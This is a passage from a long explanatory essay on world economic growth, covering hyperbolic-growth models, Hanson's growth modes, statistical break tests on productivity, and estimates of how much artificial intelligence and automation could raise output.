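The forecast had begun to fail long before 1993. World population growth peaked at about 2.3 percent a year in 1963. With B close to 1, as in von Foerster's curve, the predicted growth rate in any year is one divided by the number of years left until late 2026, or about 1.6 percent in 1963. Population was therefore growing faster than the curve predicted, and its lead disappeared only after three decades of slower growth. The curve predicted growth of 3 percent a year by 1993 and about 15 percent by 2020. The mathematician Joel Cohen remarks in *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, a Slovenian news article, that von Foerster's picture was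 correct just when it stopped being correct.

Birchenall adds an older example of the same mistake. An observer in 200 BC who extended the trend since the Neolithic would have predicted that the population would reach today's level by the year 1000. But growth in the first millennium AD was about a third as fast as in the thousand years before it.

### Roodman's fit to world output

A smooth curve also leaves out luck. A plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, which changes its growth rate and later path. Roodman therefore added random shocks at every moment to the accelerating equation, along with a term for the gradual loss of knowledge and capital. His model gives a range of possible histories from any starting point instead of a single path.

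The model's estimate of B, fitted to GWP from 10,000 BC to 2019, is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. This is about half Kremer's value of 1 but 11 standard errors above zero, so the fit clearly favours acceleration over exponential growth. Output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the simulations that start from its 2019 level. Under the model, the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

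That last number measures how strongly the model tends towards explosion, not how likely one is in the real world. Roodman regards the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the equation has left the range where it applies. New ideas take time to spread, people may change how much they invest, and the energy that reaches the earth is limited. When he extended a related model so that economic activity depletes natural resources, output accelerated and then collapsed to zero. He takes the result as evidence that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

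The fit is fairly robust to some changes in the data. Raising or lowering all the figures, by a large margin for ancient times and a small one for modern times, gives a B between 0.49 and 0.62 and an explosion date between 2043 and 2050. De Long's output series, which ends in 2000, gives a B of 0.52 and a median explosion date of 2022, a year that has passed without an explosion.

If the series starts a million years ago, B stays at about 0.52, but under the model humanity had a 98 percent chance of never taking off from its starting point. Either humanity was very lucky, or one equation with fixed constants can't describe both our distant ancestors and us. Roodman prefers the shorter series partly because language may have changed how technology develops.

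He also checked where actual history fell within the model's predicted range. If the model is right, outcomes should fall above and below its median in random order. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was increasingly high relative to the model's predictions, and from 1960 onwards it fell lower relative to them each decade. In a version fitted only to data up to 1700, output as high as that of 1820 had roughly a 10 percent chance. One such result is only mildly surprising, but several in a row in the same direction are harder to dismiss as noise, and they suggest that the Industrial Revolution was more abrupt than smooth acceleration allows.

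The explosion date implies faster growth than the world economy has had recently. By the formula above, an economy with B at 0.55 and 28 years left is growing by about 6.5 percent a year. The world economy grew by an average of 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson describes the same history as a few periods of constant growth. He treats world output as a sum of exponential curves:

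output = a₁ × 2^(t/d₁) + a₂ × 2^(t/d₂) + a₃ × 2^(t/d₃)

Each term represents a way of making a living, which he calls a growth mode. The constants a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the modes' starting sizes, and d₁, d₂ and d₃ are their doubling times, which are about 230,000 years for foraging, 900 years for farming and 15 years for industry.

Total output, the sum of the modes, can start growing faster even if each mode grows at a constant rate. Suppose farming begins as a thousandth of the economy and doubles every 900 years, while foraging hardly grows at all. For several thousand years, total output barely grows. After ten doublings, or 9,000 years, farming is as large as foraging, and soon afterwards the whole economy grows almost as fast as farming. On a long enough timescale this looks like a sudden jump, although farming has grown steadily throughout. Hanson also tried a formula in which the modes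 can help or hinder one another, so some transitions can be smoother than others.

The population figures give similar doubling times for the first two modes. The human population doubled about every 200,000 years from a million years ago to 10,000 BC, and about every 970 years from 5000 BC to 1700. For industry, the table gives doubling times of 14 years at the postwar peak and 19 years since 2000.

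Hanson uses these modes to infer what might come next. On the round numbers, the economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and grows about 60 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another mode sped growth up by a similar factor, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson himself suggests a doubling time measured in days. He also noticed that each earlier mode multiplied output by a few hundred before the next one took over. World output in 2019 was about 106 times its level in 1820, so if industry also multiplies output by a few hundred, it has only one or two doublings left.

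Two transitions are little evidence for predicting a third. The two factors, 250 and 60, differ fourfold, and a third could easily fall outside that range, if there is a third transition at all. Hanson offered the forecast only as a weak suggestion. He also used De Long's preferred series, whose fourfold adjustment for new goods makes industrial growth look faster and further advanced than it is. Without the adjustment, the industrial era has two fewer doublings.

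Hanson's approach also leads to infinity. Roodman points out that if each revolution brings the next one sooner and makes it faster, the series of revolutions ends at a finite date.

### What the evidence can decide

In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued that the long-run data give little support to smooth acceleration. Much of the debate that followed was with Roodman and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher.

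Garfinkel's first objection was that the data are too poor to support the conclusions drawn from them. Even in the 1970s, published estimates of China's then-current population differed by up to 15 percent. One database of historical population gives margins of error of 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC. Roodman checked robustness by moving all the early figures up or down together. Raising one estimate and lowering the next would be a harder test, because it would change the growth rates more.

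Kremer expected this complaint and argued that random errors would hide a link between population and growth rather than create one, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast. He also noted that McEvedy and Jones, who produced most of the estimates, seem to have thought that population surged after major inventions and then levelled off. If that view influenced their estimates, it would have biased them towards jumps. His argument addresses bias well enough, but the estimates are still guesses.

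Garfinkel's second objection was to the form of the equation. He took the hypothesis to be that the growth rate is proportional to output, as in Kremer's simple model, which makes B equal to 1. Using population data up to 1700, he estimated that B was between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range excludes 1 but includes zero, so growth before the Industrial Revolution could have been exponential.

Roodman replied that the number 1 has no special importance, because any positive B produces acceleration and eventually infinity. His own estimate of B is 0.55. He also objected to comparing curves without specifying how large and how independent the random errors should be. Without this, any curve fits, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline, because any gap between the curve and the data can be counted as error. Both points are sound, but neither shows that growth was accelerating before 1700.

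Christiano tried to show with a simple calculation that growth was much slower at first. World output rose about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BC, it would have risen 13,000-fold by AD 1, but the estimated increase was about 50-fold. He acknowledged that the result depends heavily on the figure for AD 1. If output only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same rate would imply a 100-fold increase from 10,000 BC to AD 1, which is close enough to the estimate to be believable.

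The starting date matters just as much. By Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.07 percent a year from 5000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.075 percent from AD 1 to 1700. Almost all of the acceleration Christiano found therefore took place before or soon after 5000 BC, while farming was spreading. For most of the next 7,000 years, growth fluctuated with no clear trend, even though population rose more than a hundredfold. With B at 0.55, a hundredfold increase should have made growth about 13 times as fast.

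This is the best evidence in the population record for separate modes, and it fits Hanson's account of farming well. It is weaker evidence about the jump at the start of that era, because the earliest estimates conflict with the radiocarbon record. If the radiocarbon rate for foragers was typical worldwide, growth hardly jumped when people took up farming.

Garfinkel's other reason for favouring jumps was that farming and industrial societies differ in many ways. Before industry, most people worked the land, energy came from plants and muscles, news travelled no faster than a horse or a sailing ship, and hardly anyone did organised research. Christiano answered that having many causes makes a sudden change less likely, unless something made them all change together. If they varied independently, they would produce gradual acceleration with some noise. Garfinkel replied that the causes were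 linked, as in Robert Allen's account of English wages and coal. He claimed only that jumps are at least as plausible as smooth acceleration with noise.

The smooth curve is simpler. It needs two constants, or four with Roodman's shocks and losses, while three modes need at least six. Extra constants always improve the fit, so a better fit alone is no reason to prefer the modes. Roodman also knows of no equally simple theory that would make growth jump from time to time, although he thinks the jumps may be real.

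Neither account easily explains the period from 1500 to 1820. Growth was more than twice as fast as in the previous 500 years but far slower than in the industrial era, as one would expect in a gradual transition. English productivity also began to grow around 1600, two centuries before its fastest increase. But potatoes and maize from the Americas raised the Old World's population in the same period, and Garfinkel regards this as a one-off event that hides the underlying trend. Maddison's growth rates before 1820 are also assumptions for most of the world. The record therefore supports a long farming era with nearly constant growth, followed by an acceleration over three or four centuries, which is too slow for a sudden jump but too concentrated for a single smooth curve.

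The physicist Ron Nielsen takes a more extreme view. He claims that Maddison's figures follow a hyperbola, with no stagnation before the Industrial Revolution and no take-off during it. He plots one divided by output, which turns a hyperbola with B equal to 1 into a straight descending line, and he finds no bend where a take-off should be.

The method is poorly suited to finding a discontinuity. One divided by output shrinks as output grows, and by 1820 it is less than a sixth of its value in AD 1. Modern growth therefore sits at the bottom of the graph, where a large change in the growth rate barely moves the line. Nielsen has estimates for only a handful of dates before 1820, and many of them are based on assumed growth rates. A world total can also look smooth while growth speeds up sharply in one country after another. Even Roodman, who shares the idea of an accelerating curve, finds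 that growth from 1820 to 1913 was too fast to fit it.

### Why growth stopped accelerating around 1960

World output in 2019 was about 4.6 times its 1973 level. With B at 0.55, the growth rate should have risen by a factor of about 2.3. Instead it fell from 4.9 percent a year in the postwar boom to between 3 and 4 percent.

The feedback between people and ideas works only if extra output leads to extra people, and in the twentieth century extra output stopped having that effect. Kremer's fuller model explains how this could happen. Even when food is plentiful, a population can grow by only a few percent a year, whereas his simple model assumes that it adjusts at once when technology improves. While technology improved by hundredths of a percent a year, population could easily keep up. Once technology improved faster than population could grow, income per person began to rise.

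At first, higher income meant that fewer children died, so population grew even faster. Beyond a certain level, it also led parents to have fewer children. When wages are high, particularly women's wages, parents give up more income to spend time raising a child, and education becomes more valuable, as in Galor and Weil's theory. Population growth then falls as income rises. In Kremer's model this reversal follows from the earlier acceleration, so a slowdown does not require famine or another disaster.

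Birth rates fell much as the model predicts. According to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites, women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. At today's population of 8.3 billion, Kremer's line through the historical data implies population growth of more than 4 percent a year, but the actual rate is about 1 percent.

Slower population growth directly accounts for only part of the slowdown in output growth. Between 1950–1973 and 2000–2019, population growth fell by about 0.7 percentage points, while GWP growth fell by 1.2 points. Slower population growth also can't explain why growth in output per person failed to accelerate. The population rose to more than three times its 1950 level, and in Kremer's simple model three times as many potential inventors should improve technology three times as fast. Yet output per person in the United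 States kept growing at about 2 percent a year. For the model to fit both facts, each new improvement must also have become harder to find as technology advanced. Kremer discusses such a version, proposed by Charles Jones, in which technology can keep growing at a steady rate only if the population keeps growing too.

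## Statistical tests for breaks since 1600

For most of history, estimates of world output are too sparse to date a change in growth to within a century. The frontier economies have better records, including yearly estimates of output per person in Britain from 1252 and of total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States from 1890. Economists can use formal tests on these series to estimate when growth changed, although the dates depend on the growth pattern they assume.

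### How a break test works

Economists looking for a break first assume a trend, usually growth at a constant percentage rate. They then treat each year as a possible break, fit one growth rate to the years before it and another to the years after, and measure how much the split reduces the errors. The year with the largest reduction is the best candidate. Some split will reduce the errors by chance in any noisy series, so they accept the break only if the reduction is larger than a series without breaks would normally produce. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks at unknown dates.

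The assumed trend matters because any lasting departure from it counts as a break. In Philippon's account, American TFP starts at 100 in 1947 and rises by about 2.5 points a year, so its growth rate falls from 2.5 percent to 1.25 percent after 40 years and 1 percent after 60. The table compares this path with one that also starts at 100 but grows by 2 percent every year.

| | Additive economy | Exponential economy |
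|---|---|---|
| Average growth rate, years 0–40 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Average growth rate, years 40–80 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Average yearly increase, years 0–40 | 2.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Average yearly increase, years 40–80 | 2.5 points | 6.7 points |

Neither the additive nor the exponential economy ever changes its pattern, but a test for changes in the growth rate would find a slowdown in the additive one, and a test for changes in the yearly increase would find an acceleration in the exponential one.

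### Telling the two models apart

The two models forecast TFP as follows, where h is the number of years ahead:

exponential: future TFP = current TFP × (1 + g)^h

additive: future TFP = current TFP + b × h

If both models start with the same growth rate g, the gap between them after t years, as a share of the starting level, is roughly (g × t)² / 2. When g is 2 percent, the gap reaches 2 percent after ten years. If measurement errors are typically about 1 percent, telling the models apart would take at least ten years. In practice it takes longer, because economists have to estimate the trend and the trend can change.

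Philippon updated both models each year, giving the latest figure a weight of 5 percent in the estimate of b or g, and then forecast TFP 10 and 20 years ahead. For the United States from 1890 to 2019, the exponential model's errors were about 25 percent larger than the other model's at 10 years and about 40 percent larger at 20.

Chance could produce such a result even if growth were exponential. In a 2023 version of the paper, Philippon checked how often this would happen by simulating 5,000 histories of 73 years each, in which TFP grew exponentially with the same average and volatility as in the postwar United States. The additive model forecast slightly better than the exponential one in about a quarter of them. Its advantage was as large as in the real data in only 2 percent of all the histories, and in 4 percent of those in which growth happened to slow down. This is fairly strong evidence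 against a constant growth rate since 1947, although it depends on the simulated volatility being realistic.

### The break dates

Philippon finds two breaks in British output per person between 1600 and 1914, one between 1650 and 1700 and one around 1830. He finds only one break in American TFP after 1890. His best estimate is 1933, but he thinks it could be anywhere from the late 1920s to the start of the Second World War. He links the 1830 and 1933 breaks to the second industrial revolution and to electrification.

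The 2023 version joins the two countries' records into one series for the frontier, using Britain until 1930 and the United States afterwards. The table sets TFP in 1930 at 100. Each growth rate is the yearly increase in TFP divided by its level at the time.

| Period | Yearly increase | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.1 points | 0.35% | 0.2% |
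| 1830–1930 | 0.46 points | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2020 | 4.2 points | 4.2% | 0.9% |

In this account, each break permanently raises the yearly increase. The percentage growth rate rises sharply but only temporarily, declining for a century or more afterward because the yearly increase stays the same.

Philippon estimated TFP before 1930 by raising British output per person to the power of two-thirds. This tracks TFP only if hours worked per person and capital's share of income stay constant, assumptions he calls "heroic". People probably worked longer hours after 1650, which would make the first break look larger than it was. Bouscasse and colleagues use English wages to date the break to 1600, which does not seriously conflict with Philippon's date because both methods leave several decades of uncertainty.

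Joining the two countries' data also exaggerates the break around 1930. The yearly increase grows ninefold in the joined series but only a little over threefold in American data alone, where it rises from 1.7 to 5.7 points a year (1890 = 100).

Neither computers nor the internet produced a detectable break. American TFP rose by an average of 2.3% of its 1947 level a year from 1947 to 1990 and 2.7% from 1991 to 2019, a difference too small for the test to detect. The Roots of Progress asks whether a break from computers might still be coming, since the one from electricity took until the 1930s. Philippon also notes that someone using only the data available at the time could not have recognised the 1830 break until about 1850. With a similar 20-year delay, a break in the late 1990s should be visible by now, but one in the 2010s might not be.

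### The 2026 study

Callum Jones and colleagues tested the additive model more formally on American TFP from 1890 to 2022, leaving out the war years from 1942 to 1946. They let the yearly increase drift in the additive model and the growth rate drift in the exponential one. With TFP in 1890 set at 100, the estimated yearly increase stays around 2 points until about the 1930s, climbs to about 7 points by 1950, and then fluctuates around that level.

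Each model produced a range of forecasts for ten years ahead, based only on the TFP figures up to that point. The three economists scored each model by the probability it had given to the TFP that followed. They started by giving the exponential model a 90 percent chance of being the better one, then used the scores to update this. The additive model's chance of being better stayed near 10 percent until about the 1970s, then rose to nearly 100 percent, with a short dip in the 2000s after the computer boom. The additive model's average squared error was less than half that of the exponential model.

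The data in Robert Solow's pioneering study, which cover 1909 to 1949, could not have settled whether growth was linear or exponential, because they hardly change the probability of either. Growth was slow at first, so a line and an exponential curve look alike, and the jump around 1930 made the whole series bend upwards. Solow noticed signs of a break at about 1930.

A probability near 100 percent overstates the evidence. Ten-year forecasts from neighbouring years overlap almost entirely, so the half-century in which the additive model did better contains only about five separate decades. Jones and colleagues partly allowed for this kind of problem by making the probabilities respond less strongly to the scores than the standard formula does. They don't claim the additive model is exactly right, and acknowledge that their test could not reject a curve that bends upwards only slightly.

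They also compared the models with published forecasts of productivity. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected ten-year forecasts since 1992, and these look much more like the additive model's than the exponential model's. So do those of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, except for optimistic forecasts between 2017 and 2021. This is weak evidence about growth itself, because a forecaster who believes in exponential growth but keeps lowering the expected rate after each disappointment would produce similar numbers. The additive model also forecast TFP better than the professionals did, especially between 2010 and 2020, which is stronger evidence.

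The study covers 23 countries from 1950 to 2022, and the additive model forecast better in 22 of them. Jones and colleagues name Ireland as the exception, but in their table of forecast errors the exception is Greece. Taiwan and South Korea, which are not among the 23, also grew almost linearly. China's record is ambiguous because its TFP stagnated until a break around 1980.

Most of these countries were catching up with the United States for part of the period. Catch-up growth slows as a country approaches the frontier, regardless of how fast the frontier is growing, so these results are weaker evidence than the number of countries suggests. They are more useful for showing where growth has slowed by more than the additive model predicts. Measured relative to American TFP in 1947, the euro area's yearly TFP increase fell from 3.7 points before 1991 to 1.6 points afterwards, and Japan's fell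 from 2.9 to 1.2. Denmark's stayed at 2.6, and Sweden's rose.

The abstract of the Jones and colleagues working paper describes American TFP growth as "conditionally additive", which is a more careful claim than calling it additive. It means that the next yearly increase in TFP depends on the size of the current increase, which can change, but not on the level of TFP.

### Breaks in output per person and output per hour

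Tests that assume a constant percentage growth rate give different dates. When Jones and colleagues allowed two breaks in the exponential model, they estimated that TFP growth rose around the 1940s and fell around the 1950s or 1960s. The additive model had a clear break in the 1930s but no clear date for a second one.

The economist John Fernald, whose TFP data Philippon also uses, dates shifts in American productivity growth to the 1970s, the 1990s and the 2000s. The 1970s shift is much less clear in American output per person. Dan Ben-David and David Papell found in 1998 that growth in output per person slowed in the early 1970s in most industrial countries, but not in the United States, Canada or Britain. In the United States, rising hours per person partly offset the slowdown in output per hour.

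The additive model also predicts growth in output per hour, which can be compared with these shifts. With capital's share at 0.3, output per hour eventually grows about 1.43 times as fast as TFP. The table applies this ratio to Philippon's estimate for American private business, in which TFP rises by 2.76 points a year from 100 in 1947. The measured rates are those given earlier for American business.

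| Period | Measured growth of output per hour | Growth implied by additive TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| 2004–2015 | 1.3% | 1.5% |

The additive model accounts for 1.0 of the 1.7 percentage points by which growth slowed after 1973. It explains none of the computer boom, but growth after the boom was close to the rate it implies. On this reading, growth in the 1970s and 1980s was somewhat weak, the boom was temporary, and the slowdown after 2004 was a return to trend.

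The tests on TFP could hardly have detected the boom in any case, because in the version with breaks Jones and colleagues required each era to last at least 20 years, and the boom lasted nine. They also cite work by Edge, Laubach and Williams showing that ordinary business cycles make shifts like those of the 1970s and 1990s hard to detect at the time. Fernald's approach is therefore better for dating booms than the additive tests, which are better at finding changes that last for generations.

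By the same ratio, doubling TFP multiplies output per hour by 2.7, so output per person can look exponential even when TFP grows linearly. Philippon fitted two curves to 130 years of American output per person and found that a quadratic, whose yearly increase rises by a fixed amount, fitted slightly better than an exponential. By the end of the series, the exponential was off by about 8,000 dollars, or 13 percent.

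### Does falling volatility explain the result?

Percentage growth in American TFP has become much steadier. Its standard deviation was 4.9 percent a year before the Second World War and 1.5 percent afterwards, and it fell again after 1980. In absolute terms, the yearly changes in TFP have been about equally volatile throughout. Philippon counts this in favour of the additive model, because under that model the steadier growth rates require no separate explanation.

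The additive model may also do well for a reason unrelated to the trend. *report likelihood ratios*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, compares how probable the American data since 1954 are under each model. They are about 50 times as probable under the simplest additive model as under the simplest exponential one. When both models allow volatility to decline over time, the ratio falls to about 1.6. Someone who began with even odds would then give the additive model only a 61 percent chance.

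That calculation scores forecasts one year ahead, and over one year a line and an exponential curve are almost identical. The 2023 version of Philippon's paper also finds no decisive result at one year, but finds one at longer horizons. Jones and colleagues allowed volatility to change three times in both models and still found that the additive model forecast better over ten years. The critique therefore considerably weakens the evidence from yearly changes but leaves the evidence from long forecasts mostly intact.

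### Which measure of technology is a straight line?

TFP is an index, and its curvature depends on how technology enters the production function. Economists can write technology as a multiplier A on all of output, as in the formula used so far, or as a multiplier Z on labour alone:

Y = K^α × (Z × L)^(1−α)

The two versions describe the same economy if Z equals A^(1/(1−α)), or about A^1.43. If A rises in a straight line, Z curves upwards, so at most one of them can grow linearly. Both can grow exponentially, since a constant growth rate in A means a constant growth rate in Z.

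Philippon tested A and Z on Fernald's data, each with and without workers' gains in education. The yearly increase showed no statistically significant trend in any of the four versions. They cannot all be straight lines, because some are nonlinear functions of others, so 72 years of data are too few to show which one is. He found no clear statistical reason to prefer A with education included over Z without it, and chose A partly because it is easier to forecast. The growth rate, in contrast, clearly fell. With education taken out, TFP growth fell from about 2 percent a year in the early 1950s to 0.5 percent after 2010.

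So the evidence against a constant growth rate since the war is much stronger than the evidence that any particular measure follows a straight line. Which measure does so matters in the long run, because output per hour rises by ever larger amounts if it is A, but eventually by the same amount each year if it is Z. Philippon adds that the twentieth-century gains from schooling, and from opening skilled jobs to women and black men, may be impossible to repeat, in which case future increases would be smaller.

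### A line whose slope keeps jumping

Enough straight lines can approximate any curve. With three breaks since 1600, Philippon's additive model has eleven adjustable constants, by the count in *report likelihood ratios*, compared with two for a simple exponential. In the critique's test on the long British series, which allowed both models the same number of breaks, the exponential model fitted far better. The likelihood ratio of 3,742 to 1 is not credible, and the critique says that an error in the fitting is more likely than a ratio that large. Still, the result suggests that the additive model's advantage does not extend to the centuries before good TFP data are available.

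For the period since 1890, Jones and colleagues ran a stricter comparison. They gave the exponential model two breaks and the additive model only one, and the additive model still forecast better by the end of the period.

The Roots of Progress accepts that TFP has grown linearly in recent decades but objects that Philippon's model leaves the most interesting part unexplained. Growth has accelerated over long periods, so breaks should become larger and more frequent. The model instead gives a break the same chance every year, between 0.5 and 1 percent, or one every 100 to 200 years on average. After each break, the new yearly increase is a percentage of TFP at that time. This percentage rose from 0.35 in 1650 to about 0.9 in 1830 and more than 4 around 1930, and the model does not explain why.

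Philippon accepts that the breaks produce most of the upward curve in the historical record. His series therefore accelerates over the four centuries, and growth is additive only between breaks. Three breaks are too few to show whether they occur at random or result from the size of the economy, as Kremer's theory would suggest.

The choice of model also affects how much a past invention still matters. Philippon calculates that if the jump around 1930 had come 20 years earlier, American TFP under exponential growth would be 58 percent higher today and output per hour twice as high, because every later improvement would have multiplied the early gain. Under additive growth, TFP would be 10 percent higher and output per hour about 15 percent higher. He finds the exponential result wildly implausible. His intuition is reasonable, but it isn't independent evidence because nobody can observe that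 history.

### What the models predict

In his 2022 paper, Philippon projected American GDP from 2020 to 2060 with population held constant. His central forecast from the exponential model is that GDP doubles (range 1.6 to 2.6 times the 2020 level), which is average growth of about 1.7 percent a year. His central forecast from the additive model is that GDP reaches 1.59 times the 2020 level (range 1.42 to 1.76), or about 1.2 percent a year. Even in the additive model, incomes rise by a larger amount each year rather than stagnating.

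If new eras begin as rarely as Philippon estimates, there is an 18 to 33 percent chance of at least one within 40 years. If one began, the yearly increase would jump and his central forecast would be far too low. Roodman's accelerating curve gives a more extreme forecast, in which growth rises every decade instead of falling.

Data from the next decade or two may not show whether growth is additive or exponential. By Philippon's figures, the exponential forecast is about 5 percent above the additive one in 2030 and 12 percent above it in 2040. The computer boom left output per hour about 11 percent higher than additive TFP growth implies, so another boom of that size could make additive growth look exponential until nearly 2040.

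## Why growth stayed near 2 percent, and whether artificial intelligence could change that

American output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, even as electricity, jets, computers and the internet arrived. Economists have two main explanations for why such different inventions left the growth rate almost unchanged. Both are also relevant to how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect growth.

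### The six cases compared

The table collects the best estimates for each case. The records measure different things, so the sizes of the accelerations are only roughly comparable.

| Case | Share of the economy touched | Years from invention to peak effect | Size and length of the acceleration | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Nearly all work | Several thousand | World population growth rose from about 0.01% to 0.04% a year | Yes, though climate may share the credit |
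| Industrial Revolution | Modernised industries produced 29% of British output, 1780–1860 | About 90, counting from Watt's engine | English TFP growth rose from 0.2% to 0.5% a year | Yes |
| Electricity | Motors supplied 78% of factory power by 1929 | About 40 | Growth of factory output per hour rose from 1.3% to 5.6% a year for a decade | Mostly not; it fell back to 2.1% |
| Aviation | Domestic airlines earned about 0.9% of GDP | About 80 | 0.04 points a year at the peak, in the 1980s | No |
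| Computers | Information technology earned 3 to 4.5% of income | About 30, counting from the microprocessor | 1.5 points a year for nine years | No |
| Internet | 80% of American households had broadband by 2015 | No clear peak | Perhaps 0.3 to 0.4 points a year for a decade | No |

Only the first two accelerations lasted, and each of those rows in the table covers a series of inventions rather than a single one. Steam alone added at most about 0.4 percentage points a year to British growth, and its contribution was already shrinking after 1870. If the table listed steam instead of the Industrial Revolution, that row would look much like the one for computers.

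Syverson estimates in his Economic Innovation Group essay that each general-purpose technology adds 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth for a decade or two, which would raise output by 10 to 35 percent in total. At that rate, growth of 2 percent a year would require 7 to 20 such technologies per century, more than anyone counts. Most growth must therefore have come from smaller improvements, which helps explain why total growth is smooth but not why it stays near 2 percent.

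### Ideas that take more and more research

In 1995 Charles Jones proposed that growth holds steady only because research effort keeps rising. The easiest discoveries tend to come first, so later ones take more work:

growth rate of technology = q × R / A^b

A is the level of technology, R is research effort, q is a constant, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b were zero, a fixed number of researchers would keep technology growing at a constant rate, but with b above zero, that same number produces slower and slower growth.

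Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). By then, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or about 4.3 percent a year, while the growth per unit of effort had fallen by a factor of 41. The extra effort made up for most of this decline, but TFP growth still fell by nearly half.

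The economist Pietro Peretto has a theory that could also explain the national figures. In it, a larger economy supports more firms, and each firm does research on its own products. Total research rises but is spread over more projects, so growth stays constant even if ideas are no harder to find. The chip figures help test this explanation because they measure progress on one well-defined goal, which still took far more people. But chipmakers were working near physical limits, and other industries may not have been.

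Jones and Tonetti set b at 3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), based on the work of Bloom and his co-authors. At that value, research effort has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep the growth rate constant. Sustaining TFP growth of 1.4 percent a year would require research effort to grow by 4.2 percent a year, close to the rate Bloom and his co-authors found. If research effort stopped growing, TFP growth would halve in about 24 years.

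Research effort has grown faster than population because a rising share of people became researchers, but that share cannot keep rising forever. If research effort eventually grows only as fast as the population, and the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology will grow by about a third of a percent a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, considers such stagnation highly plausible because the United Nations expects population growth to slow. He thinks it about 75 percent likely that population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth in incomes.

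The theory explains how growth could hold up better than it explains why the rate was so constant, since nothing in it keeps research effort growing at a steady pace. Davidson finds a similar weakness in most growth theories. They produce a constant rate only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and a slight change makes growth die away or run to infinity. Peretto's theory avoids this, but in it the number of firms has to grow faster than the population, which is hard to square with the concentration of many markets in a few large companies. Davidson therefore puts more weight on the possibility that the era of 2 percent growth is a passing phase. (If TFP growth since the war has been additive, as Philippon argues, there is also less constancy to explain.)

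### Why unlimited software would add about 2 percent

The second explanation is that the tasks a new technology doesn't improve can limit its effect on economic growth. Jets, for example, saved little time on an average trip because passengers spent most of the trip on the ground.

Divide all tasks into software, S, and everything else, O. Suppose that producing goods takes both and that neither is a good substitute for the other. A simple equation for this is:

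1/Y = a/S + b/O

Y is output, and a and b are now constants that reflect how much of each kind of task production requires. In a competitive economy, software's share of income, s, equals the share of the right-hand side that a/S makes up. The other term, b/O, is then (1 − s)/Y. If software becomes unlimited, a/S falls to zero and only the other term remains, so:

new output = Y / (1 − s)

With software at 2 percent of American GDP, dividing by 0.98 gives the gain of about 2 percent that Jones calculated.

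The equation assumes a particular degree of substitution between the two kinds of task. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is higher when producers can more easily replace one thing with another. It is 0.5 in the equation above. For any value below 1, Jones and Tonetti derive:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

They also apply the formula to cognitive work, meaning everything a person could do remotely with a computer, and assume it earns a third of GDP. The table gives the rise in output for several values of σ.

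| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They give the gain from cognitive work at that value as 18 percent, though their formula gives 19. The size of the gain depends heavily on σ, because at 1 or above, an unlimited supply of even one kind of task would make output infinite.

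The income share of computers is good evidence that σ is below 1. When something becomes abundant and cheap, its share of income rises if it can easily replace other things and falls if it cannot. Computers' share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computing power kept growing enormously. Studies of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour also mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. In Jones and Tonetti's framework, these estimates are upper limits for σ because they include the effect of firms handing new tasks to machines.

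Past computers could not take over most other tasks, but a more capable technology might. The calculation also holds the output of all other tasks fixed. If machines did all cognitive work, the people who used to do it could move to the remaining tasks and raise output there too, so the 19 percent is too low as a forecast for after those workers had changed jobs.

### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti argue that growth continued for 150 years, despite the limits imposed by weak links, because machines kept taking over more of the links.

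In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. At the moment of switching, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving at the task much faster than people would have. This gives a simple formula:

TFP growth = general improvement + capital's share of income × machines' lead

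General improvement includes people getting better at their tasks and anything else that raises productivity everywhere. Machines' lead is the number of percentage points by which they improve faster than people each year. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the figures are:

1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

Almost all TFP growth thus came from machines improving faster than people. The estimates start from the number of tasks machines were doing. No official source records this, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and judge how far each had been automated at different dates. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, they took over an average of 1.7 percent of the tasks still done by people.

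As machines take over tasks, the workforce can concentrate on fewer of them, which raises output per worker even if nobody gets better at their work. With σ at 0.3, this effect is 1.43 times the rate of automation, or about 2.4 percent a year. That is slightly more than the 2.3 percent growth in labour's measured productivity, so none of that growth is left to be explained by people getting better at their work.

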